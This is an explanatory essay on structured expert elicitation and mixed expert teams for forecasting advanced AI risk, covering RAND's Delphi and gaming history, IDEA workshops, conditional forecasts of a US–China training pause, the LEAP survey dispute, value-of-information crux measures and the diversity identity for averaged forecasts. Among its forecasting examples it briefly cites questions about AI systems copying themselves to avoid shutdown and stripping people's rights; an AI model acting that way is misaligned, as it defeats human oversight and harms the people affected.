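# Structured expert elicitation and mixed expert teams for forecasting and strategy on advanced AI

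## What structured expert elicitation is and why it is used for advanced AI

Structured expert elicitation means collecting expert judgements through a fixed, documented procedure designed to reduce known biases. Regulators and researchers use it when a decision depends on something nobody can yet measure, such as the chance that a reactor's safety systems fail together or the rise in sea level by 2100. Several groups now apply it to advanced AI, often with mixed teams of machine-learning researchers, economists, game theorists, former officials, historians and specialist forecasters.

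The engineer Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes the aim as getting carefully reasoned judgements from specialists about an uncertain matter in their own field, often as probability distributions. He adds that elicitation should not be treated as an easy substitute for doing the science. The European Food Safety Authority, which relies on expert panels for much of its work, agrees in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* that suitable data come first, and says formal elicitation exists to counter the psychological biases that arise when data are weak. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, lists the usual biases: people anchor on irrelevant numbers, lean on events that come easily to mind, look for evidence that supports what they already believe,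 and trust their own judgement too much. Some questions need more procedure than others, so More, Bampidis and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments*, allow for informal, semi-formal and formal elicitation.

Unlike structured elicitation, an opinion survey asks many people the same questions only once and reports the spread of answers. Respondents never learn what the others thought or why, so mistakes that a colleague could have quickly corrected stay in the results. Committee members do discuss their reasons, but the most senior or most fluent member can dominate, and the group usually produces a text that everyone can sign, which leaves out their disagreements. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents on a one-dollar contract roughly implies a probability of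 30 percent. Traders have a financial incentive to be accurate, but they don't have to explain their reasoning, and the contract needs an event that someone can settle before the traders lose interest. Structured elicitation is meant to let experts exchange reasons, as a committee does, while protecting each person's independent judgement.

### Origins at RAND

Most of the methods in use today go back to the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force in the 1950s. The best known is the Delphi method, in which experts give judgements and reasons anonymously over repeated rounds, and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave the first open account of it. Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized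 bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end, so the highest went from 100 times the lowest to about twice it. Nobody has been able to check whether the final answers were more accurate, because no such attack has happened.

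*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported this narrowing of opinions over the rounds, or convergence, in most of RAND's trials. The largest early study was Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered. They used six panels, on subjects from space travel to the prevention of war, and sent each panel four questionnaires roughly two months apart. When they repeated a question, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width.

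For one of those questions, an early AI forecast, the automation panel estimated when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the third round the median answer was 1995, with the middle half of the panel between 1985 and 2025. Before the fourth round Gordon and Helmer added a note that "comprehend" meant only being able to respond to printed questions, and the median moved to 1990, with the middle half between 1984 and 2000. No machine could do this in 1990 or in 2000. Convergence like this is hard to interpret, since part of the narrowing may have come from panellists starting to answer the same question. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) ran a Delphi study with a panel of AI specialists on when various AI products would appear and whether people should want them.

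Herman Kahn, also at RAND, worked on scenarios rather than estimates of dates. A scenario is a hypothetical sequence of events, told in enough detail for people to think it through. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, credits Kahn with persuading the Air Force that different paths to a nuclear war could have very different outcomes, some much worse than others. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, stated that scenarios are not predictions. They make analysts deal with details that are easy to miss in abstract argument, and they can substitute for case histories when real cases are scarce.

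Political games have people act out such a story. In *Political Gaming*, Bloomfield (1959) describes games in which teams play governments and umpires rule on whether moves are plausible. At RAND, a separate "nature" team introduced new crises when play slowed. In a three-day game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, ten teams dealt with a coup in Poland. Goldhamer and Speier (1959) reported on RAND's own games in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* and valued them for teaching, trying out strategies before using them in real events, and finding research questions. Games sometimes produced concrete findings too. *Global-Change Scenarios*, from the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, recounts a 1960s exercise about a Soviet invasion of Iran in which one participant realised that the local supply of usable jet fuel was ten times larger than planners had thought, because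 households there cooked and heated with kerosene.

Bloomfield rejected using games for prediction because Americans playing Russians remain Americans. Two Cold War games built at RAND in the mid-1950s, one by mathematicians and one by social scientists, give another reason for caution. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) compares them. Players of the mathematicians' abstract game used nuclear weapons repeatedly. In one session they used them as early moves, and a third player representing the Middle East then occupied both superpowers. Players of the social scientists' more realistic game never used nuclear weapons. The article attributes the difference to realism, which it says made players feel the weight of their choices. That may be right, but the games also differed in their rules and in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Still, the different outcomes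 make it hard to treat what happens in a game as evidence about the world without asking who designed it.

Mixing disciplines was part of the idea early on. In 1967, Olaf Helmer argued that a player facing an intelligent opponent has to consider sides of a problem that a narrow specialist would normally ignore (quoted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*). Today's tabletop exercises on AI are meant to broaden participants' thinking in the same way, as was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and generalist forecasters debated threats to humanity.

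### Probabilities, rankings and proposals

A panel can supply a probability, a ranking of options or a proposal for action. It can also estimate a quantity, such as a future price or a date, which can be checked in much the same way as a probability. Gordon and Helmer collected all of these in a single study, and their results show why a panel's skill at one may be weak evidence of its skill at the others.

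A great advantage of probabilities is that events can eventually test them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent of them happen. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, on which lower is better. It is the average, across all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

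Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − outcome)²

Suppose four out of five events happen. A forecaster who said 80 percent every time has four errors of 0.2 and one of 0.8. The squared errors add up to 0.80, and their average, 0.16, is the score. A forecaster who said 95 percent every time scores 0.1825, which is worse because the one miss is penalized more heavily. Saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The score rewards not only calibration but also telling apart the events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster who gave 90 percent to the four events that happened and 20 percent to the one that did not would score 0.016, a tenth of the first forecaster's score. (Some tournaments also add the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every figure.) Five questions are far too few to separate skill from luck.

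A superforecaster is a generalist forecaster with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which competed in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The project gave the name to roughly the top 2 percent of its forecasters each year. Superforecasters' record rests mostly on political and economic questions that closed within about a year. It is good evidence of general skill with probabilities, but much weaker evidence about whether they can forecast twenty years ahead.

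Rankings have no such test, because no later event settles whether one option was better than another. Gordon and Helmer's automation panel rated ten remedies for unemployment on effectiveness, desirability and the chance that governments would adopt them, and the averages on these three scales rose and fell together. The more effective measures may also have been more desirable and more likely to be adopted, but it seems at least as likely that panellists formed one overall impression of each measure and based all three ratings on it. An analyst can check whether a second panel or a different wording produces the same order, but agreement is evidence only that the ranking is stable.

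Proposals are harder to check than forecasts. The war-prevention panel suggested 42 measures and then estimated the effect of the ones it favoured. Assuming that governments pursued those measures vigorously, the group's median probability of a major war within ten years fell by 75 percent. When Gordon and Helmer calculated the reduction for each person separately, the median reduction was 25 percent. Both figures relied on the judgement of the people who had suggested the measures. The estimates are also conditional on a policy, and if governments adopt it, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A panel's good Brier score on ordinary questions is therefore only indirect evidence for its proposals, which need separate scrutiny of their feasibility, their side effects and the ways an opponent might defeat them.

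### Why advanced AI invites these methods and strains them

Expert elicitation is used for advanced AI partly because there are few precedents to estimate from. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by breaking it into smaller failures, many of which have a record, and combining the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works in nuclear power and aerospace because the ways of failing are reasonably easy to specify in advance, which is not true of general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and it borrows from five research traditions because it finds no single one sufficient. Estimating the damage from AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, for example, requires knowing what the models can do, what criminals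 want and can afford, how hospitals defend themselves and what an outage costs, and hardly anyone knows all of this.

People will have to make decisions about advanced AI before the data are available. Jackson and colleagues note that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers to use "state of the art" modelling of systemic risks but doesn't define the term, and that California's SB 53 also leaves the details of risk assessment open. Whoever fills in those details will use expert judgement in some form. Gordon and Helmer's argument for their own study largely applies here too. Planners will rely on intuition anyway, so they may as well collect it systematically.

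That argument assumes there is expertise to collect. Morgan points out in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* that on some topics nobody knows enough to make an informed prediction. How much of the future of AI this applies to is an open question. A researcher who trains large models plainly knows something about next year's models, but it is much less clear that this knowledge helps predict employment in 2045 or the behaviour of rival governments. Gordon and Helmer found that uncertainty grew roughly in proportion to how far off an event was. For an event that the median panellist placed 36 years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from 24 to 60 years.

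Feedback on expert judgments is also scarce. Questions about benchmark scores or company revenue can resolve within months, but the ones that matter most to governments tend to resolve decades later or never. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) distinguish forecasts, which can eventually be scored against an outcome, from quantities such as the chance that an attacker with given abilities beats a given defence. That chance is a rate under stated assumptions, and the result of a single attack is consistent with a wide range of rates. Rare catastrophes are hard to learn from even when the question resolves. The difference between a 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of disaster could be decisive for policy, but if no disaster happens, panellists who gave those estimates receive nearly identical Brier scores on that question (0.0001 and 0.0025).

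Structured elicitation is also slow and can be expensive. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and they report that some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. The results capture expert opinion at one point in time, and few sponsors can afford to repeat the study. AI moves fast enough that part of the briefing may be out of date before the last round.

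Experts' interests can also bias their forecasts, even without dishonesty. Many of the people who know most about frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and others have careers or funding tied to the belief that the danger is great. One of Gordon and Helmer's panellists objected that an expert who expects a forecast to influence events may start shading it, and Gordon and Helmer conceded that such a person becomes partly "a would-be manipulator of the future". They had drawn 35 of their 82 respondents from RAND's own staff. Anonymity removes the pressure panellists put on one another, but it does not remove the bias from a panellist's outside interests or from an interest the whole panel shares.

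### A workshop from invitation to report

Suppose a policy institute wants to know how likely AI-assisted attacks are to shut down a large hospital network within three years, and what governments should do about it. Its staff first assign roles. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* distinguishes the decision-makers who need the answer, the analysts who design the exercise, the facilitators who run it and the experts who provide the judgements, and says that anyone with two roles should disclose it. The analysts test their draft questions on a couple of specialists, then invite about twenty people, including machine-learning and security researchers, an economist or two, a game theorist, a hospital administrator, former officials, a historian of technology and several superforecasters. Each declares any financial interests, reads a short briefing,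 and sends in private estimates with reasons. When the group meets, the facilitator shows the spread of answers without names and leads a discussion of the reasons behind the highest and lowest. Often two people have understood "shut down" differently, and the analysts fix the wording on the spot. Small groups drawn from different fields then write proposals, and other participants, playing a ransomware gang, a health ministry and an AI company, try to make them fail. Before leaving, everyone submits a second private estimate, and the analysts combine these into a group figure. The estimation steps follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Some weeks later the participants check a draft of the report. The published version gives the exact questions, the range of answers and the combined figure, the main reasons on each side, and the proposals with any objections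 the group could not answer.

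## Setting the question and choosing a format

People rarely express strategic worries about AI as questions that a panel can answer. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, note that arguments about AI and the economy tend to combine three questions: how capable AI will become, what capable AI would do to growth and jobs, and what governments should do about it. Two people who both expect mass unemployment may disagree on nearly every underlying point, and asking a panel only the combined question would not reveal this. Karger and colleagues therefore collected forecasts of the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, a probability for each scenario, and separate estimates of the effects of six policies.

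### From a worry to a forecast

"Would an international pause reduce risk?" also needs to be more specific. It leaves open what would pause, who would agree to it, which risk is meant and when to check the result. Experts could answer it without hesitation while each interpreting it differently.

The question has to define "risk" as an event that a stranger could recognise in the news. Extinction is a common choice. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, defined it as fewer than 5,000 people left alive at some point before 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) used the broader "existential catastrophe", which also covers a world economy that stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. These definitions describe the outcomes people fear most, but no panel will ever get useful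 feedback on its forecasts of them. The choice of definition also affects the estimates. The sceptical half of the participants in *Roots of Disagreement* put existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1 percent, and AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years at 1 percent.

For the pause, a smaller event is more practical, such as AI causing at least 100,000 deaths within twelve months. The question also needs a rule for what counts as "causing". In a question about a much smaller accident, McCaslin and colleagues required that later analyses could not attribute the incident entirely to human error or malice. That rule could exclude an attack that a terrorist used AI to plan, so a panel worried about misuse would need a different one.

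The forecast's end date matters more than it seems to. If the forecast window closes when the pause ends, the pause will look excellent, because developers will have built hardly anything dangerous by then. If the window runs ten years longer, panellists can consider whether anyone used the time well or the danger was only delayed.

The next step is to define the terms of the pause. A two-year ban on very large training runs, agreed between the United States and China with inspections, is a different policy from a public promise by five companies. A mixed team is useful here because a machine-learning researcher will ask whether a limit on computing power still catches dangerous models once training becomes more efficient, and a former official will ask whether either government would let inspectors in. Some conditions, such as test results, are much easier to observe than a treaty. METR,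 an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran a pilot, *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters gave forecasts conditional on hypothetical test results.

Finally, analysts have to choose how a question will be resolved. Official statistics are best where they exist, but no agency publishes an agreed count of deaths caused by AI, so for questions like this analysts need to name judges in advance and say what the judges should do if the evidence is unclear. McCaslin and colleagues faced this problem when an expert proposed "advanced, planning, strategically-aware" AI as a warning sign. Their question resolves as yes if Joe Carlsmith, who defined the term, declares by 2030 that he is at least 90 percent confident such a system exists, with an expert panel as a fallback. This makes the question easy to resolve, but forecasters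 have to predict Carlsmith's opinion as well as the technology.

The format in which people give a probability can affect their estimates. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" beside examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. For a question about catastrophe, it is worth trying both formats on a few people first.

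The analysts could then put this pair to the panel:

> Suppose that before the end of 2028 the United States and China bring into force a written agreement that allows inspections and, for at least two years, bans training any AI model with more than 10^25 computing operations. What is the probability that at least two of the three named judges conclude that AI caused at least 100,000 deaths within some twelve-month period between January 2029 and the end of 2040? What is the probability if no such agreement comes into force before the end of 2028?

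Subtracting one answer from the other does not give the effect of the pause, because governments may agree to one only after something has gone wrong. The writer Scott Alexander illustrates the problem with an election in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). If the opposition tends to win when the economy is already bad, a forecast of a bad economy after an opposition victory is little evidence of what the opposition would do to it.

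Suppose a panellist believes the agreement would cut the risk by a third whether or not a serious AI accident has already happened, from 15 percent to 10 if it has and from 6 percent to 4 if it hasn't. The panellist also thinks an accident would have come first in 80 percent of the futures with an agreement, but in only 10 percent of those without. The panellist's honest answers to the pair of questions are then 8.8 percent with the agreement and 6.9 percent without it. A minister reading those two numbers would conclude that pausing raises the risk, when the panellist believes it lowers it.

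Analysts can partly correct for this problem by asking for four forecasts instead of two, splitting each branch by whether a serious accident happened before the end of 2028. Alexander describes adding background variables in this way until only the policy differs, but points out that ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 branches, too many to ask of human forecasters. A panel can manage one or two variables, so it should choose the ones most likely to cause both the policy and the harm. The analysts can also ask the causal question directly ("assume both governments sign for reasons that have nothing to do with an accident"), though nobody will ever be able to score the answer.

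The request for proposals should be separate from the forecasting questions, and should probably come later. It might read, "What should these two governments do in the next two years to lower this probability? Who would have to agree, what would it cost, and how could a company or a government get round it?" A forecast about one kind of pause can't bring out a better idea, such as a narrower ban or a shared system for reporting accidents. In Gordon and Helmer's study, panellists estimated the benefits of measures they had suggested themselves. Collecting forecasts on the obvious options first reduces this problem, because nobody yet has a proposal to defend.

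### The dispute over LEAP's progress scenarios

The answer to a precisely worded question can still be hard to interpret when the question depends on other people's judgement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from LEAP, a monthly forecasting survey that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question described three versions of AI in 2030, including a slow one in which AI is a useful assistant and a rapid one in which it surpasses people at most mental and physical work. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose each version as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's figure for the rapid version was 23 percent, which the original report presented as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

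A vote share differs from a probability. A candidate expected to get 55 percent of the vote may be nearly certain to win. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, calculated how far the two numbers could differ. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, and expects the panel to recognise it 90 percent of the time but also to call slower progress "rapid" 20 percent of the time. This person should give a 36 percent chance that the panel's verdict will be "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).

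LEAP had asked for something different again, the share of panellists who would choose "rapid", and the best answer to that question depends on the scoring rule. In titotal's example, about 86 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and about 20 percent if it were not. LEAP scores by squared error, which rewards the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, so the same person should answer 35 percent. If LEAP scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20 percent.

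Hardly anyone does this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it scenario description. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later said he had misread it, and others probably did too. The answers behind the 23 percent are therefore likely a mix of plain probabilities and predicted vote shares, and nobody can now separate them.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was not very slow. It included AI that could do half of day-long freelance software jobs and robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes, and respondents had no slower option. The institute's researchers replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That is a fair defence of the question, but it means the figure for "slow" gives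 very little information about how many people expected slower progress than the scenario described.

The institute corrected the report and its own announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also agreed to add that panellists would be choosing the scenario that best matches actual progress. It still defended asking about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute something to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal concedes that it concerned one question out of 18.

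Being able to score the answers is a good reason to ask about the panel's verdict, but it does not make them probabilities of rapid progress. titotal suggests also asking for the respondent's own probability for each scenario, even though nobody can score it. The Forecasting Research Institute's later wording is better in this respect because it first asks for a real probability, although still one about the panel's verdict. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP panellists gave the probability that more than half of them will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, and then the year in which they would expect this if it happens.

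The same summary also defines the system inconsistently. In the main text, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In a footnote, it must beat the top human performance on most non-physical tasks, which is a higher standard of skill. The year also needs careful reading because it is conditional. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100 and, if that happens, an even chance of it by 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at about 40 percent.

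### Which questions are worth asking

A well-worded question can still waste a panel's time if no possible answer would change anyone's view of the larger issue. A crux is a question whose answer would noticeably change that view. To rank candidate cruxes, the Forecasting Research Institute uses "value of information", which McCaslin and colleagues define as "how much knowing the answer to a question would change an individual's belief". The measure averages the possible changes in belief, weighting each by its probability.

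Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and thinks a crux has a 30 percent chance of turning out "yes". A yes would raise the expert's estimate to 34 percent, and a no would lower it to 14 percent.

Expected shift = 0.30 × (34 − 20) + 0.70 × (20 − 14) = 4.2 + 4.2 = 8.4 percentage points

The two halves are equal, as they always are when the expert's numbers are consistent, because the weighted average of the two later estimates must equal the starting estimate (0.30 × 34 + 0.70 × 14 = 20). A facilitator can quickly check this average, and if it isn't 20, the expert should revise one of the numbers.

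If an event would push the same expert to 90 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected shift is just 1.4 points. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and distinguish them from the cruxes they were looking for. People arguing about AI often offer red flags when asked what would change their minds, which is one reason those conversations make no progress.

The shift in points is a simplified version. The institute's formal measure uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of measuring how far one probability distribution is from another. For an old estimate p and a new estimate q of a yes-or-no event, it is

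KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of this quantity over the two answers, weighted by their probabilities. In the worked case it is 0.30 × 0.0534 + 0.70 × 0.0123, or about 0.0246. That number is hard for most people to interpret, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the maximum possible value, which is what the expert would gain from learning whether the catastrophe happens. For an expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent, the maximum is 0.500, so this crux has about 4.9 percent of the maximum value and the red flag has about 2.3 percent. The red flag has nearly half the value of the crux by this formula, but only a sixth when measured in points, because the formula gives extra weight to large changes of mind.

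Dividing by the maximum also makes it fair to compare people whose initial forecasts are far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1 percent and would move to 3.37 percent if a crux with a 20 percent chance came true, and to 0.41 percent if it didn't. The expected shift is less than one point, yet the crux is worth over 9 percent of the maximum, about twice as much as in the worked case.

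If the aim is to understand a disagreement, a related measure called value of discrimination estimates how much the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people's views. It is negative when both expect the answer to drive them further apart. One of the best questions Rosenberg's participants found was whether, before 2030, testers would see AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Even that answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

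Both measures depend on people's guesses about how they will react to future news, and those guesses may well be wrong. Neither takes into account whether the answer would change a decision. A question that moves an estimate from 20 to 34 percent is of little use to a government that would act the same way at either figure, but a much smaller shift could matter a great deal if it crosses the government's threshold for acting. Analysts should therefore ask decision-makers what they would do differently after each answer, and drop the question if no answer would change what they do.

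### Conditional trees and crux maps

A conditional tree is a set of possible events leading towards a distant outcome, with an estimate of how much each event would change the outcome's probability. To build them, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then suggested events that were at least 10 percent likely to happen by an early date and would raise this estimate a lot. They chose the best one, made it more concrete and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. By default they repeated this for two later dates, each time assuming that the earlier events had occurred. For the pause, an early event might be the two governments agreeing by the end of 2027 on how to verify large training runs, and a later one might be an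 inspector finding a secret run.

A separate team turned the experts' ideas into 75 finished questions. The team drafted several versions of each question and compared how well they preserved the original idea, how they could resolve wrongly, how easy they would be to resolve, and how much effort they would require from forecasters. Sometimes the team changed a threshold to make the answer less certain in advance. One question was about AI systems taking away people's ordinary rights by 2030, for instance by freezing assets that affect at least 1 percent of a country's population for over a year.

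Eight superforecasters then estimated how they would react to each answer. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). This is encouraging, but the comparison favoured the interview questions, because McCaslin's team had designed them to bear on extinction, whereas the platforms' questions were simply popular. The eight raters were also all fairly sceptical about AI risk. The best interview question scored 6.3 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.28 percent for the best platform question, so even the best interview question would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

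The interviews also had practical problems. Experts kept proposing dramatic, unlikely events, and some, mostly older professors, would not stick to the format. The interviewers also regretted not asking how likely each event was, since the value of information can't be calculated without those probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues now recommend shorter interviews and only one or two finished questions from each. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the public forecasting site Metaculus, pairs four of their best questions with the extinction question so that anyone can forecast the combinations.

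Starting from scenarios takes less work. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends a method suggested by Peter Scoblic and Tetlock, in which forecasters imagine several futures and then write short-term questions whose answers would be early signs of which one is coming. Another essay, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, recommends borrowing someone else's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. This can quickly show whether two people disagree about the probabilities or about which events matter.

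All of this assumes that people understand the terms in the same way. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project started a step earlier, by mapping the debate. Its diagram, built in modelling software, has a node for each disputed hypothesis and links that show how one hypothesis bears on another, ending in the likelihood of various kinds of AI failure. The map is meant to separate disagreements about how the world works, such as whether AI systems will be safe by default, from disagreements about quantities, such as how soon superhuman AI will arrive. It also includes doubts about the exercise itself, including how far to trust long-range forecasts.

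To check the concepts with experts, the project's researchers adapted pile sorting, a method from anthropology. An expert gets cards with terms from the debate, groups them in whatever way seems useful and explains the grouping aloud, adding or duplicating cards as needed. An interviewer can then learn that two people use "human-level AI" to mean different things before asking either of them for a date. When the researchers described the method, they had tried it only among themselves and could summarise the results well only through long discussion. A full map is too much work for most panels, but sorting cards with three or four people from different fields is quick and could catch the sort of misunderstanding that changed the median in Gordon and Helmer's IQ-test question.

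### Matching the format to the purpose

A sponsor who wants several things from a panel will usually need more than one format. For the pause, an IDEA group could produce the conditional forecasts and a nominal group the proposals. In the nominal group technique, people write ideas alone, share them in turn, discuss them and vote privately. A tabletop exercise could then test the leading proposal by having participants play governments and companies as a story unfolds. If the panel has split into two camps, it may be worth the considerable effort of an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

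The table's row for adversarial collaboration is based on Rosenberg and colleagues' project, and the duration for Delphi is Lorenz and Fritz's estimate. The other figures are rough planning assumptions, and actual values vary a lot. Cost is given in hours of participants' time because fees differ widely; at $200 an hour, 100 hours comes to $20,000. Staff time is extra, and for scenario workshops and tabletop exercises it can easily cost more than participants' time.

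| Purpose | Format | Typical size | Typical duration | Participants' time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates or rankings from people who can't meet, or who might defer to one another | Delphi | 15–30 | 3–4 months for three rounds | 50–200 hours | Slow; people drop out, and answers can narrow without improving |
| Probabilities and quantities, with reasons | IDEA | 10–20 | 2–6 weeks, or a two-day workshop | 50–150 hours | Needs precise questions and a skilled facilitator |
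| A ranked list of proposals | Nominal group | 5–10 | About 2 hours | 10–20 hours | Little time to examine any one idea |
| Finding out why two camps disagree | Adversarial collaboration | 22 (11 from each side) | 8 weeks, with about 35 moderated calls | About 1,200 hours | Very expensive, and the camps may not move |
| Widening the range of futures that planners consider | Scenario workshop | 15–30 | 1–2 days, after weeks of preparation | 120–480 hours | Gives no probabilities; a vivid story can seem likelier than it is |
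| Finding flaws in a plan when others react to it | Tabletop exercise | 10–30 | Half a day to a day, after weeks of design | 40–240 hours | One run is one story, and the designers' assumptions shape it |

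## Choosing the participants

The usual argument for a mixed team is that answering questions such as the one about a pause takes more knowledge than any single profession has. This is sensible, but the evidence for including some kinds of specialists is much better than for others.

### What each discipline is invited for

Forecasters have the strongest claim to inclusion because they have measured track records. Karger and colleagues cite research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought good generalists could match specialists on some AI risk estimates, but were unsure about very technical ones, such as how much a model helps an attacker at a particular step of a cyberattack.

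Machine-learning researchers can explain to a panel what AI systems can do now and what the next ones will probably do. A panel needs this even when it has plenty of test results. Jackson and colleagues point out that benchmarks indicate whether a capability exists but reveal little about how likely or how harmful its use would be. Any advantage these researchers have in forecasting AI's wider effects is mostly assumed.

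Economists contribute knowledge of how technologies spread. When Karger and colleagues asked economists why very capable AI might raise growth only modestly, the most common reason was slow and uneven adoption. The economists compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity figures. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips. These reasons are useful because they are specific enough for the rest of a panel to dispute, but they don't show that economists' forecasts are more accurate.

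A historian could check whether electricity and cars are typical cases or just the famous ones. That benefit is also assumed, and there is a risk of relying too much on the past. Karger and colleagues suspect their respondents may have done this with the past data that the survey displayed prominently beside each question.

The panel may not need a separate game theorist. Game theorists are supposed to ask how an opponent will respond, but other specialists can ask this too. Jackson and colleagues, who come from other fields, criticize most current models of AI risk for treating attackers and defenders as static, when both adapt during an attack and from one month to the next. People with formal skill can also leave out what real governments care about, as RAND's mathematicians did in the 1950s when they built an abstract game in which players used nuclear weapons freely.

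The case for including finance specialists is that they estimate rare losses for a living and know how investors would react if a pause looked likely. However, insurers can check a model of flood damage against flood records, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Policy specialists should know which proposals a government could actually pass and enforce. Karger and colleagues asked every group how likely the United States was to adopt each of six economic policies by the end of 2026. All the groups gave low probabilities, so if none of the policies passes, their scores will probably be too close to show whether policy specialists are better at judging this.

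### Why an average can beat its members

There is a mathematical reason for wanting people who differ. Suppose several people forecast a quantity whose true value is θ. Call one person's forecast s and the average of all the forecasts c. Each person's error can be split into two parts:

s − θ = (s − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring both sides gives

(s − θ)² = (s − c)² + (c − θ)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ)

Now average this over everyone in the group. The last term disappears, because the differences between the forecasts and their own average always add up to zero. What remains, after moving one term across, is

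(c − θ)² = average of (s − θ)² − average of (s − c)²

or, in words, group error equals average individual error minus diversity. "Diversity" here means only how far the forecasts are spread around their average. With forecasts of 10, 20 and 60 and a true value of 40, the average forecast is 30.

| Forecast | Squared error (distance from 40) | Squared distance from the average (30) |
|---|---|---|
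| 10 | 900 | 400 |
| 20 | 400 | 100 |
| 60 | 400 | 900 |
| Average | 566.7 | 466.7 |

The group's squared error is 566.7 − 466.7 = 100, which matches (30 − 40)². Here the group also beats its best member, whose squared error is 400, but the identity guarantees only that the group's squared error is no larger than its members' average.

If a better forecaster who says 30 replaces the person who said 60, the average individual error falls from 566.7 to 466.7. But now everyone is too low, diversity falls to 66.7, and the group's error rises from 100 to 400. The person who said 60 had helped the group because their error was in the opposite direction from the others'. This is the best argument for a mixed team. Machine-learning researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues are likely to be wrong in the same direction, so a somewhat less accurate outsider may improve their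 average.

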